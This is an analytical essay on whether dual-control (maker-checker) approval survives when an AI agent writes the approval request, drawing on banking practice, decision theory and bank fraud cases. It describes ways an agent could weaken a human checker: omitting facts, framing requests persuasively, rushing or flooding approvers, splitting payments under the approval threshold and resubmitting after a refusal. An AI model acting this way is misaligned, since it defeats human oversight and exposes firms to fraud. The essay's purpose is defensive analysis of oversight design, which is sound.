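# Whether dual-control approval survives when the AI writes the approval request

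## What dual control is, and what changes when an AI agent writes the request

Dual control is a rule that an action takes effect only after a second party approves it. It is also called the four-eyes principle, the two-person rule or dual authorization. Banks use it for payments, loans and guarantees, armies for nuclear launches, and some software firms for changes to live systems. In a bank, the maker prepares a transaction and the checker reviews and approves it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) explains these roles to Citi's business customers, who can have the bank's software hold a payment until a checker releases it.

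AI agents have started to take the maker's place. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file. To act, it issues a tool call, which is the exact machine instruction, including amounts, recipients and other values. If a firm wants a human checker to approve the action first, the checker reads an approval request, which means everything the checker receives about the action before deciding. The agent often writes this request, so the checker relies on a description supplied by the party under review.

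### Acting together and acting in turn

Dual control is a form of separation of duties, the practice of splitting a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. Anderson (2020), in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes two forms. In dual control, people act together on one decision, like two officers who must turn their keys at the same moment at consoles too far apart for one person to reach both. His civilian example is the bank guarantee, a promise to cover a loan that another bank has made. Guarantees attract fraud because one bank watches the account while the other bank's money is at risk, which gives a fraudster time to take the loan money before anyone raises the alarm. No bank should want a single manager to be able to issue a guarantee.

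The alternative to joint approval is to have different people handle successive steps. In company purchasing, for example, one person decides to buy, another places the order, a third records the delivery, and a fourth pays. Anderson thinks this arrangement often matters more, because it divides knowledge as well as access.

The terminology is somewhat inconsistent. Anderson uses "dual control" only for people acting together. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* reserves the term for operations that need two people present at once, and the payment-card industry's definition, the PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control*, refers to entities "operating in concert". Maker-checker approval fits this usage only partly, since two people judge the same transaction but one after the other.

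That order affects what the second person knows. In Open Risk Manual's account of the missile example, both officers first compare the code in the launch order with a code in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer has the key to only one lock. Neither has to rely on what the other says. A checker in a payments office, by contrast, normally starts from whatever the maker entered.

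### What the control is for, and what it takes for granted

Kayhan says a second approval should reduce the danger from scams, stolen passwords, processing errors and fraud by employees. In each case one person is deceived, impersonated, mistaken or dishonest, and the hope is that the second person is not. Two people who collude can defeat dual control, so the US government's catalogue of security controls, *NIST SP 800-53* (as copied by G5 Cybersecurity), raises the option of rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

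Dual control works only if the checker is competent and independent of the maker, and Open Risk Manual includes both words in its definition. NIST, the US standards agency, is stricter about competence. Its *dual authorization* entry requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. Two names on a form don't guarantee independence. Anderson notes that a system administrator might create two shadow users who approve a large payment between them, and that criminals find it simpler to take over two clerks' computers than to corrupt two clerks.

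The definitions mostly don't state a further assumption, that the checker sees the real transaction. One of Anderson's fraud cases shows what can happen when the checker doesn't. Between 2013 and 2015, Feezan Hameed stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank. He logged on as the customer, set up a batch of payments, then telephoned the owner or financial controller and posed as the bank. He asked the victim to prove their identity by computing a code on their security device. The code released the batch, so the victims gave a valid authorization for payments they had never seen.

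Bookkeeping software does not close this gap. Its standard formal model, which David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987, ensures that every transaction keeps the books in balance, but Anderson points out that a payment to the wrong account also keeps them in balance.

### One supplier payment, with a clerk as maker

Suppose a printing firm owes its paper supplier €48,200. The production manager decided to buy the paper, a purchasing clerk raised the order, and the storekeeper recorded the delivery. An accounts clerk, called the maker, matches the supplier's invoice against the order and the delivery record, then enters the payment on the bank's website.

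The accounts manager is the checker. She opens the payment on her own device, and the bank's software shows her the payee's name, account number, amount and date that the clerk typed. She can also open the order, the delivery record and the invoice, which come from three other parties.

A thief could email the clerk in the supplier's name with a new account number. If the clerk believes the email, the payment request will have a real invoice and the right amount, but the account will belong to the thief. The manager will catch this if she compares the account number with the one on last month's payment, or calls the supplier on a phone number she already had. If she only checks that the amount matches the invoice, she will miss it. Dual control often fails in ordinary ways like this.

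### The same payment, with an agent as maker

The firm then hands the clerk's job to an agent. The agent reads the mailbox, including Tuesday's email, matches the documents and prepares a tool call such as `create_payment(payee="Paper supplier", account="...6614", amount=48200.00, currency="EUR")`. It also tells the accounts manager that the paper supplier's invoice for €48,200 is due today and matches the order and the delivery record, and asks for approval to pay it. Everything in the request is true, but it does not mention that the account number changed on Tuesday.

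| What can reach the accounts manager | Who produces it with a clerk as maker | Who produces it with an agent as maker |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Purchasing clerk | Purchasing clerk, or the agent if it also places orders |
| Delivery record | Storekeeper | Storekeeper, though the agent may only summarize it |
| Invoice | Supplier | Supplier, though the agent may only summarize it |
| Amount, account number, date | Clerk enters them, bank software displays them | Agent sets them in the tool call; she may see only the agent's description |
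| Explanation of the payment | Clerk | Agent |
| Moment of arrival, and how many others arrive with it | Clerk, at typing speed | Agent, at almost any speed |

In this example, the agent's wording and omissions weaken the check, but it could also weaken it in other ways. It can mention the new account after eight lines of reassuring matches, or send the request at 5:20 p.m. on a Friday with a note about late fees. It can send sixty requests in an afternoon, and Anderson warns that staff have a limited "compliance budget" for security routines that get in the way of their work. It could also split the bill. Kayhan tells small firms that they can limit checking to payments above a chosen value. With a limit of €10,000, the agent could settle the invoice in five payments of €9,640, none of which would reach the manager.

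All of this can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. An agent that aims for brevity will leave things out, and one that takes the thief's email as true will repeat the thief's story in cleaner prose.

A human clerk could do all of these things, and some do, but a clerk usually fills in a bank's form, which leaves little room for persuasion, and handles only one step in a chain of several people. An agent can take over the ordering, the matching, the payment entry and the explanation, leaving those steps separate only on the organization chart. Kayhan also counts deterrence among the benefits of a second approval, because an employee who expects a check is less likely to attempt wrongdoing. It is far from clear that an agent, which has no job to lose, responds the same way.

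Some evidence still comes from sources other than the agent, such as last month's bank statement or a phone call with the supplier. How useful the approval is depends a good deal on whether such evidence reaches the checker and whether she examines it.

### Three ways of asking

The loosest form of approval is a reply in the chat. The agent asks whether it should pay the paper supplier, the manager types "yes", and the agent takes that as permission and issues the tool call. Unless other software intervenes, nothing ties her "yes" to a particular account number.

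Another common form is a card, which shows the agent's own text in a box with buttons to approve or refuse. Software holds the tool call until the approver clicks, so the agent cannot go ahead on its own, but it still decides what she reads. Both forms are agent-written requests.

The last form is a system-generated request, a card that software builds from the tool call itself and that the agent cannot edit. Such a card would show the account ending in 6614 even if the agent would have left it out. That is a real improvement, though the manager learns little from the digits unless she knows the old ones. Many products could combine the two kinds of card, with the agent's summary above the system's values. How well approval works would then depend a good deal on which part people read.

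### How far banks let agents go in late 2026

Banks treat outside AI agents very differently from their own. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents may not move customers' money, though authorized connections can still read balances. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) adds Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley to the banks that restrict or block such agents. Part of the banks' difficulty is telling who has agreed to what. Some customers had given agents their passwords, and a banking source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) said that a bank cannot call the resulting transactions unauthorized.

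Agents already prepare payments inside banks. ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to ‘digital employees’* (2025) reports that BNY, a large US custody bank, had more than a hundred "digital employees" by November 2025, according to its chief executive. Human staff review their work. *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study by Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers, later put the number at nearly 140. It describes one agent that reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, works out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a human to review. This is the same arrangement as the printing firm's, with a much narrower task. Validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%.

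Those figures measure speed and backlog. The case study gives no catch rate, the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse. It reports that reviewers sent back some of the agent's responses out of old habit, though the responses were not wrong, and that the team dealt with this by "coaching, recalibration, retraining". The reviewers may just have been stubborn. But if a team adjusts an agent whenever reviewers object, it will eventually get an agent whose work passes review without necessarily being right.

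Banks' corporate customers are doing similar things. Centalion, the Geneva commodity trader formerly called Gunvor, has an agent that prepares trade finance instruments from plain-language instructions. These instruments are related to the bank guarantee, Anderson's textbook case for having two people decide together. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026), the company says issuing them takes about 55% less processing time, and a treasury employee still approves every transaction.

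In these examples, the agent prepares the work and a person releases it. The examples come from announcements and company accounts, so they cannot show how common this pattern is across the industry. Auditors have noticed that it strains their methods. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, told Daly that control tests cover single steps, such as a transaction approval, but an agent needs to be tested on its whole sequence of actions, including unexpected paths.

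### A law that asks for two humans

At least one law requires a two-person check on AI. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which excludes a large part of the obvious uses. It has also not taken effect yet. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 December 2027 as the date for this class of system.

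In banking terms, the machine is the maker and two people are the checkers. The recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one checker to be the person operating the system. Paragraph 5 does not specify what evidence the checkers must examine. Two officers could therefore study the same match on the same screen, and anything misleading on it may well mislead them both.

The printing firm's manager is in the same position whenever the agent's text is all she reads. Suppose she receives a hundred payment requests that contain a thief's account number. Without an approval step, all hundred payments go through. With one, she might refuse sixty if the requests are worded plainly, but perhaps only two if the agent has worded them to get them approved. The firm can count on only those two refusals if the agent goes wrong, even though sixty would look good in a report on the control.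 The question is whether the human's approval adds protection that the agent cannot remove by how it words the request.

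## Theory: when a second approver adds protection, and when the author of the request removes it

A second approver can catch bad requests that the first one misses. If each approver misses a bad request with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one approver's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's, then n approvers all miss it with probability m^n. With m = 0.2, one approver lets through 20% of bad requests and two let through 4%.

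Suppose the printing firm asks its finance director to approve payments after the accounts manager, and both read only the agent's text. If the text leaves out that the supplier's account number changed on Tuesday, neither of them can notice the change, and the director's approval adds no protection. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

To allow for it, let s be the share of bad requests that hide the problem from everyone who reads them. All of these pass. The rest pass only if every approver misses the problem, so the total share that passes is

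s + (1 − s)m^n

With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, two approvers let through 13.6% of bad requests, compared with 4% if s were 0. A third approver lowers this only to 10.7%, and no number of approvers can bring it below 10%. Halving s to 0.05 helps more than adding any number of approvers, because two approvers then let through 8.8%.

A firm can easily underestimate how many bad requests two approvers would let through. If it tests one approver with planted bad requests, it will find that 28% pass. Squaring that figure gives an estimate of about 8% for two approvers, but the true share is 13.6%.

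The formula is crude because it treats a bad request as either impossible for anyone to catch or equally hard for everyone. Milder differences in difficulty also matter. Suppose every approver catches the easy half of the bad requests, and each independently misses 40% of the hard half. The average miss rate is still 20%, but two approvers let through 8% of bad requests, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Multiplying overstates the protection whenever approvers find the same requests hard.

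The value of s depends largely on the form when a clerk fills in a bank's form, but it depends on the agent when an agent writes the request. If the agent leaves the problem out of every bad request, s is 1 and the number of approvers makes no difference.

### What extra approvals cost

Extra approvers also refuse more good requests. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme ways of arranging decision makers. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, approval from any one decision maker is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

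Dual control is a small hierarchy. In the table, we keep m = 0.2 and s = 0.1 and assume that each approver independently refuses 5% of good requests by mistake.

| Approvers who must all agree | Bad requests that pass, if mistakes are independent | Bad requests that pass, if 10% hide the problem | Good requests that someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
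| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | almost none | 10.0% | 40.1% |

If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, adding a second approver stops about 1.4 more bad requests but refuses 47 more good ones. A third stops only 0.3 more bad requests and refuses another 45 good ones. That might still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal leads to a phone call and a wrong approval costs €48,200. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added the cost of evaluation and worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree.

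A polyarchy can also arise by accident. Suppose a checker refuses a payment, and the agent rewrites the request and sends it again. If the checker judges each version afresh and misses the problem 20% of the time, the payment has a 36% chance of passing within two attempts and a 49% chance within three. Repeated attempts are easier for an agent, which can produce a new version in seconds, than for a clerk, who would soon annoy colleagues. To preserve its hierarchy, a firm should therefore show the checker every earlier refusal of the same action.

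### How redundancy can backfire

Scott Sagan's work on nuclear security gives further reasons to doubt that more checkers mean more safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons, which Norman (2004) summarizes with his own examples in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

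One reason redundancy can fail is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls a common-mode error, where a single event disables all the redundant parts. Norman gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident destroyed that part and disabled all the hydraulics. An added component can also create a new danger. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with Sagan's case of aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all engines stop, but more likely that one catches fire and brings down the plane. Similarly, an added guard could be an infiltrator. An added approver poses less danger, since a corrupt third approver cannot pass a payment that the other two refuse.

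He can still do harm if the other two relax because he is there. Sagan calls it shirking when people check less thoroughly because they know others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the problem was missed partly because so many people were involved. That is a guess, and even careful reviewers would miss a fault if they all relied on the same wrong drawing. Experiments on pairs of people have measured the loss of effort more directly. In the example above, two approvers would do no better than one careful approver if sharing the job raised each one's miss rate from 20% to about 45%.

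Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has been added. A firm might raise the limit on payments its agent can prepare from €5,000 to €50,000 because a manager approves each one. If her approval is weaker than the firm believes, the firm could be more exposed than it was with the lower limit and no approval.

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of these mechanisms. As the simulated facility hired more guards, security first rose, then fell before it reached the desired level, because the number of infiltrators grew and the capacity to supervise guards did not. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation caused no decline by itself, but left the facility more vulnerable to a common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is internally consistent, but it cannot show how often real guards behave this way, because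 Ghaffarzadegan built it mostly from Sagan's hypotheses. He also reports that some of Sagan's readers disagreed, including Yellman, who thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

Norman adds that if a safety rule gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will bypass it, for instance by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. An accounts manager who wants suppliers paid on time has a similar reason to approve a queue of requests without checking them carefully.

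### Formal and real authority

Approving a request without examining it can also be a sensible choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They attribute the gap between the two to differences in information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart.

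In their model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and learns what each is worth with probability e. The boss makes her own inquiries and learns the same with probability E. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favorite, which gives her αB on average, where α measures how well their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her inquiries, she can expect

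EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose E = 0.3 and e = 0.9. She decides on her own knowledge 30% of the time and accepts his proposal 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). She holds all the formal authority, but he has real authority about twice as often as she does. An uninformed boss, in the paper's phrase, "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, because the alternatives are to do nothing or to pick a project blindly.

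The model also predicts how much she will check. The benefit of a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe)B, so it shrinks as the subordinate becomes more capable and better aligned with her. If αe rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the benefit falls to a tenth of what it was. A manager whose agent has prepared a thousand correct payments therefore has good reason to read the next request less closely. That saves her time on ordinary payments, but a harmful request will probably reach her when she has stopped reading carefully.

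Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and an agent can bring about at least two of them:

- **Overload.** A boss with many subordinates learns less about each proposal. Sixty requests in an afternoon have much the same effect.
- **Urgency.** The less time remains before a project loses its value, the shorter her investigation. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she may skip it altogether. A last-minute request on a Friday exploits this.
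- **Several bosses.** If they share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and can hope that another will.

The paper qualifies the last two points, on urgency and on having several bosses. It suggests, without a full model, that a subordinate with a bad project may delay his proposal on purpose, so a sensible boss might treat lateness as a warning and look harder. The result for several bosses can reverse if a quick look takes little effort and a thorough one takes prohibitively more, because many quick looks may then uncover more than one person would. But this calculation multiplies the chances that each boss learns nothing, so it works only if the bosses do not all depend on the same misleading text.

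In this theory, a boss can gain from losing some control. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, so a boss who is too busy to intervene much gets more initiative from him. This benefit matters much less for payments, because paying a thief belongs with cases such as embezzlement, which Aghion and Tirole contrast with their model. In those cases, both sides know beforehand which actions are wrong, and more checking improves behavior.

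A footnote in the paper matters more for approvals than the main result. The boss rubber-stamps everything because even the subordinate's favorite project leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. If one of the possible projects would cause a loss, and the subordinate can prove which project he is proposing, she does better to refuse until he gives her evidence that rules out the harmful one. The accounts manager is in this position, since paying a thief is much worse than paying late. She does not need to know as much as the agent if she can demand proof and is willing to refuse without it.

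### Persuading an approver who knows the sender's motive

Knowing that the agent wants her approval is not enough to protect a checker, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants to be right, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she would acquit everyone, and with complete evidence she would convict 30%. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he chooses how to investigate. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

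The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose that 70% of an agent's proposed actions are safe, and the approver approves an action only if she is at least 90% confident that it is safe. She refuses everything if she knows only the 70% figure, and approves just the safe actions if she has full information. An agent that wants as many approvals as possible can get more than 70% of its actions approved by describing every safe action favorably and using the same description for some unsafe ones.

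Out of 1,000 actions, 700 are safe. The agent can describe all 700 favorably, along with about 78 unsafe ones, before the approver's confidence in favorably described actions drops below 90%, because 700 divided by 778 is 0.9. She approves 77.8% of all actions, including about 26% of the unsafe ones. Her reasoning is correct, because a favorable description does mean a 90% chance that the action is safe.

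In general, if a share p of actions is safe and the approver requires confidence t, the share of unsafe actions that can pass is

p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

or all of them, if the formula gives more than 1. Being stricter helps. An approver who requires 99% confidence lets through only 2.4% of the unsafe actions in this example.

The approver stops 74% of unsafe actions, so she does far better than if she approved everything, but no better than if she refused every request unread. Her 90% threshold implies that she considers one wrong approval as bad as nine right approvals are good, so the 78 bad approvals cancel out the 700 good ones. The agent therefore gets all the benefit of the information.

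The approver provides less protection when bad requests are rare, as they presumably are among supplier payments. If 95% of requests are safe and she needs 90% confidence to approve, she would approve everything even with no information. The agent's best strategy is then to tell her nothing useful, and she catches no bad requests. Higher stakes restore some protection because she requires more confidence. If 99.5% of payments are genuine and she requires 99.9% confidence, about 20% of the bad ones can still get through.

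All this depends on assumptions that an AI agent meets only partly. The most important is commitment, which means that the sender chooses a way of describing cases before seeing any of them and keeps to it, and that the receiver knows what it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include a school that chooses a coarse grading scale. An agent can resemble such a school if its standard payment summary covers the invoice, the order and the delivery but never the account's history, because it then describes genuine and fraudulent payments in the same words. A firm could learn this pattern by testing the agent on many known cases, but most approvers will not have done so, and a new model or a changed instruction could suddenly alter the pattern.

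Nothing forces an agent to be truthful either. Suppose it can write anything and the approver knows that it always wants a yes. The agent's praise then carries no information, so a rational approver who starts at 70% confidence goes back to refusing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so 77.8% is a ceiling in this example.

That ceiling holds only if the approver is rational, knows how many proposals are safe, and allows for the agent's motive. If a tired manager takes "matches the order and the delivery record" at face value, the agent could get all 300 unsafe actions past her. The theory therefore gives the best case for the human, and experiments are needed to measure how approvers perform in practice.

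The model also assumes that the sender controls all the information and wants approval whether or not the action is safe. The printing firm can break the first assumption by giving the manager last month's bank statement. As for the second, even an agent with no wish to deceive can learn to leave out awkward facts if its developers adjust it whenever reviewers object.

### When silence counts against the sender

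Another branch of the theory is much more hopeful. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The salesman can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase. He credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (1981).

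Suppose the supplier's account is equally likely to have been in use for five years, two years or one month, or to have changed on Tuesday. The agent knows which, and can prove it or keep quiet. If the agent always kept quiet, the manager would assume something in between, so an agent with a five-year-old account would do better by proving its age. The manager would then know that a silent agent's account is at most two years old, so an agent with a two-year-old account would also do better by proving it. The same reasoning applies to the one-month-old account. The manager can therefore infer from silence that the account changed on Tuesday.

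This undoes the persuasion result because safe and unsafe requests no longer share a description. Under commitment, the agent describes a five-year-old account as vaguely as a new one, so the approver can't tell them apart. Without commitment, and with proof available, the agent discloses the evidence for the best requests, then for the next best, until the approver can distinguish them all.

The conditions are demanding, however, because the manager has to know that the fact exists and that the agent has it. She may never notice that a free-text summary leaves out the account's history, because no summary ever includes it. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme assumption.

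Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the available facts, so the salesman reports the k most favorable ones. A rational buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported, but she cannot tell whether it is mediocre or disastrous. Suppose the agent knows twenty things about a payment and the manager reads eight lines. Eight reassuring matches are enough to fill those lines, whether or not the account changed on Tuesday. The omission does more damage here than in Milgrom's model, where the facts are interchangeable pieces of evidence about quality, because a single fact about a payment can outweigh the other nineteen.

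These results favor mandatory fields, which are items that every approval request must contain. If every payment request has a line for the date the payee's account number last changed, the manager can see when that date is missing. Mandatory fields also let the firm, rather than the agent, choose the few facts that get her attention.

A mandatory field helps an approver detect fraud only if it is almost always filled in on honest requests, so firms that tolerate incomplete forms lose most of the information the field could provide. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payment requests are fraudulent, and the field is blank on all 10. If it is filled in on every honest request, a blank field always indicates fraud. But if it is also blank on 20% of the honest requests because the records are incomplete, the approver sees 208 requests with blank fields, and 198 of them are honest. A request with a blank field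 then has a 95% chance of being genuine, so an approver who needs 90% confidence will approve it.

The entries must also be true, and an agent can put a false date in a field as easily as in a sentence. Software can avoid this by filling the field from the bank's records or from the tool call itself, and formal proofs exist about approval software of that kind. Even accurate fields cover only the dangers that someone foresaw. If a firm adds a line to the form after each new fraud, the form will eventually grow so long that managers again read only part of it.

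### When the checker takes the maker's side

So far we have assumed that the checker wants to stop bad requests. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) drops that assumption. His model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor whose job is to find out how productive the worker is. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof, which she can hide but cannot forge. If the proof would cost the worker money, he can pay her to report that she found nothing.

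Tirole's remedy is to make the deal unprofitable by having the owner pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay her to hide it. If hiding a fact is worth €6,000 to the worker, the reward has to be about €6,000, or somewhat less if side payments are awkward to make and lose some of their value as a result. The owner can also reduce what the worker would gain from a false report. Rotating the checkers, which NIST suggests, helps too. No court will enforce a bribe, so the parties have to trust each other, which is harder when they seldom work together.

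Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add an earlier deal in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking, rather than to misreport what she found. They find that the owner can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost, but has to guard against it if supervision is expensive or seldom produces information.

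An AI agent usually has no money to offer the manager, but it can save her work. A tidy summary spares her from opening the invoice, the order and the delivery record, and in return the agent gets an approval without an inspection. Neither side has proposed a deal, and the agent may be unaware of one, but the result resembles the bargain in which the supervisor stops looking. If the firm replaces the manager with a second copy of the same model, not even this exchange is needed, because both copies may accept the same false email for the same reason. That shared error is part of s in the formula, and rewarding honest reporting will not reduce it.

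Tirole's remedy could still work on a human manager. A bonus for proving that a payment is bad gives her a reason to look past the summary, provided she can get the old bank statement or has a phone number for the supplier that did not come from the agent.

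## Bank inquiries and court findings: how approved transactions went wrong

Courts, banks and investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a second approver, and sometimes a third, approved a bad transaction. People, not AI agents, prepared these transactions, but the approvers relied on information someone else gave them, as the printing firm's manager does. The table groups the cases by why the second check failed.

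| Case | Cause | Who checked | Loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | Shared misreading | Two people after the maker | About $504 million, until an appeals court sided with the bank | A routine review the next day |
| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Shared misreading, probably | One person after the maker | None | A problem with account balances, about 90 minutes later |
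| Société Générale, 2008 | Accepted explanation | Control staff in several departments | €4.9 billion | A capital calculation, then a phone call |
| Punjab National Bank, 2018 | Collusion, according to prosecutors | Officials at one branch | About 65 billion rupees (£729 million) on one group of firms | A request for new guarantees after an official retired |
| Bybit, 2025 | False display | Several signers | $1.46 billion | The money was gone |

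None of them came to light because an approver reread the original request.

### Citibank and Revlon: one wrong belief, three people

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Judge Jesse Furman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described how this happened in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), after a trial over whether the lenders could keep the money.

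A few lenders were leaving the loan that day. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's software was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying every lender, which would also trigger interest payments to all of them. To keep the principal (the sum originally borrowed) inside the bank, staff had to redirect it to an internal "wash account".

The payment screen had three relevant fields: principal, front and fund. Under Citibank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in all three. The maker and the checker both worked in India for Wipro, a contractor. The maker filled in only the principal field, and the checker saw nothing wrong. The final approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, also believed that the principal field was enough. He replied that the payment looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

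The software then showed a warning that money would leave the bank and a prompt to confirm, but it did not show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning was also consistent with a correct payment, and the staff went ahead.

All three people believed the same wrong rule, so the extra approvals added no protection against this common-cause failure. Nothing in the request was hidden. The two empty fields were on the screen, and a colleague who knew the manual could have spotted them in seconds. The three would probably have stopped too if the warning had included the $900 million figure.

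A routine review the next morning uncovered the error. Even then, the approver first suspected a software fault because he still thought they had filled in the screen correctly. Looking more carefully at the same screen probably wouldn't have helped him.

Citibank asked for its money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $504 million. Judge Furman ruled in their favor under a rule that protects creditors who are paid what they are owed and don't know the payment is a mistake. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the cent, and he thought it would have been close to irrational for the lenders to suspect that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made an error of that size. The lenders were relying on controls they had never seen, much as a reviewer checks less carefully because others have already checked.

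The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set that judgment aside in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022). It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have inquired, and that the loan was not due for another three years. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. Automation alone would not have prevented the error, because an agent that had learned the wrong rule from these three colleagues would have filled in the same single field, possibly on every loan.

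### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. The payment was stuck in the bank's systems, so an employee entered it by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with fifteen zeros, which the employee should have deleted. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error.

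About 90 minutes after the credit appeared, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry some hours later. It said no money had left the bank and that other controls would have stopped a payment of that size.

The sum was roughly three-quarters of what the world economy produces in a year, and both employees had it in front of them in digits. They may have been equally unfamiliar with the screen, or the second may have approved the entry without checking it. It isn't clear from the newspaper's account which happened. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a clearer screen would help someone who misread the amount but not someone who never looked at it.

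The employee who caught the error was looking at balances, so the zeros on the entry screen could not mislead them in the same way. The size of the error also helped. If the checker had approved $28,000 instead of $280, the balances of a bank as large as Citigroup might well have looked normal.

### Société Générale: 74 alerts and an answer for each

At Société Générale the checkers did notice that something was wrong. They asked about it many times and accepted the answers.

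Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, was supposed to take little risk on the direction of the market. From 2005 he placed growing bets on shares and stock indexes, and hid them by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that his overall position looked small. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's inspectors counted 947 of these fictitious trades and 115 pairs of trades that disguised his profits. He chose types of trade that nobody would confirm with the other party for some time, and canceled them before anyone did.

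Kerviel was in effect the maker, and the checkers were staff in operations, accounting and risk management, who examined trades after he entered them. The inspectors found 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008, counting every email exchange that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly in his trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the remaining ten.

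The market-risk team raised 25 of the alerts, more than any other team. It blamed them on recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems, told Kerviel and his superiors when he had exceeded a limit, and made sure the figure came back down. The staff who reconciled the trading desk's figures with the accounts raised another 13. They asked good questions but did not test his explanations, even improbable ones. His superiors heard about some of these anomalies in April and May 2007 and did not react.

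In June 2007, accountants comparing the bank's books with those of a subsidiary found mismatches of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Colleagues told them that someone had entered the wrong counterparty (the other party to a trade), and the accountants did not investigate further.

The inspectors concluded that staff had seldom broken the bank's procedures. The procedures mostly required staff to resolve discrepancies, and canceling a trade did that, so Kerviel could close an alert himself by deleting the entry that had caused it. The procedures did not explicitly require anyone to check whether his explanations were true, and hardly anyone did so unprompted.

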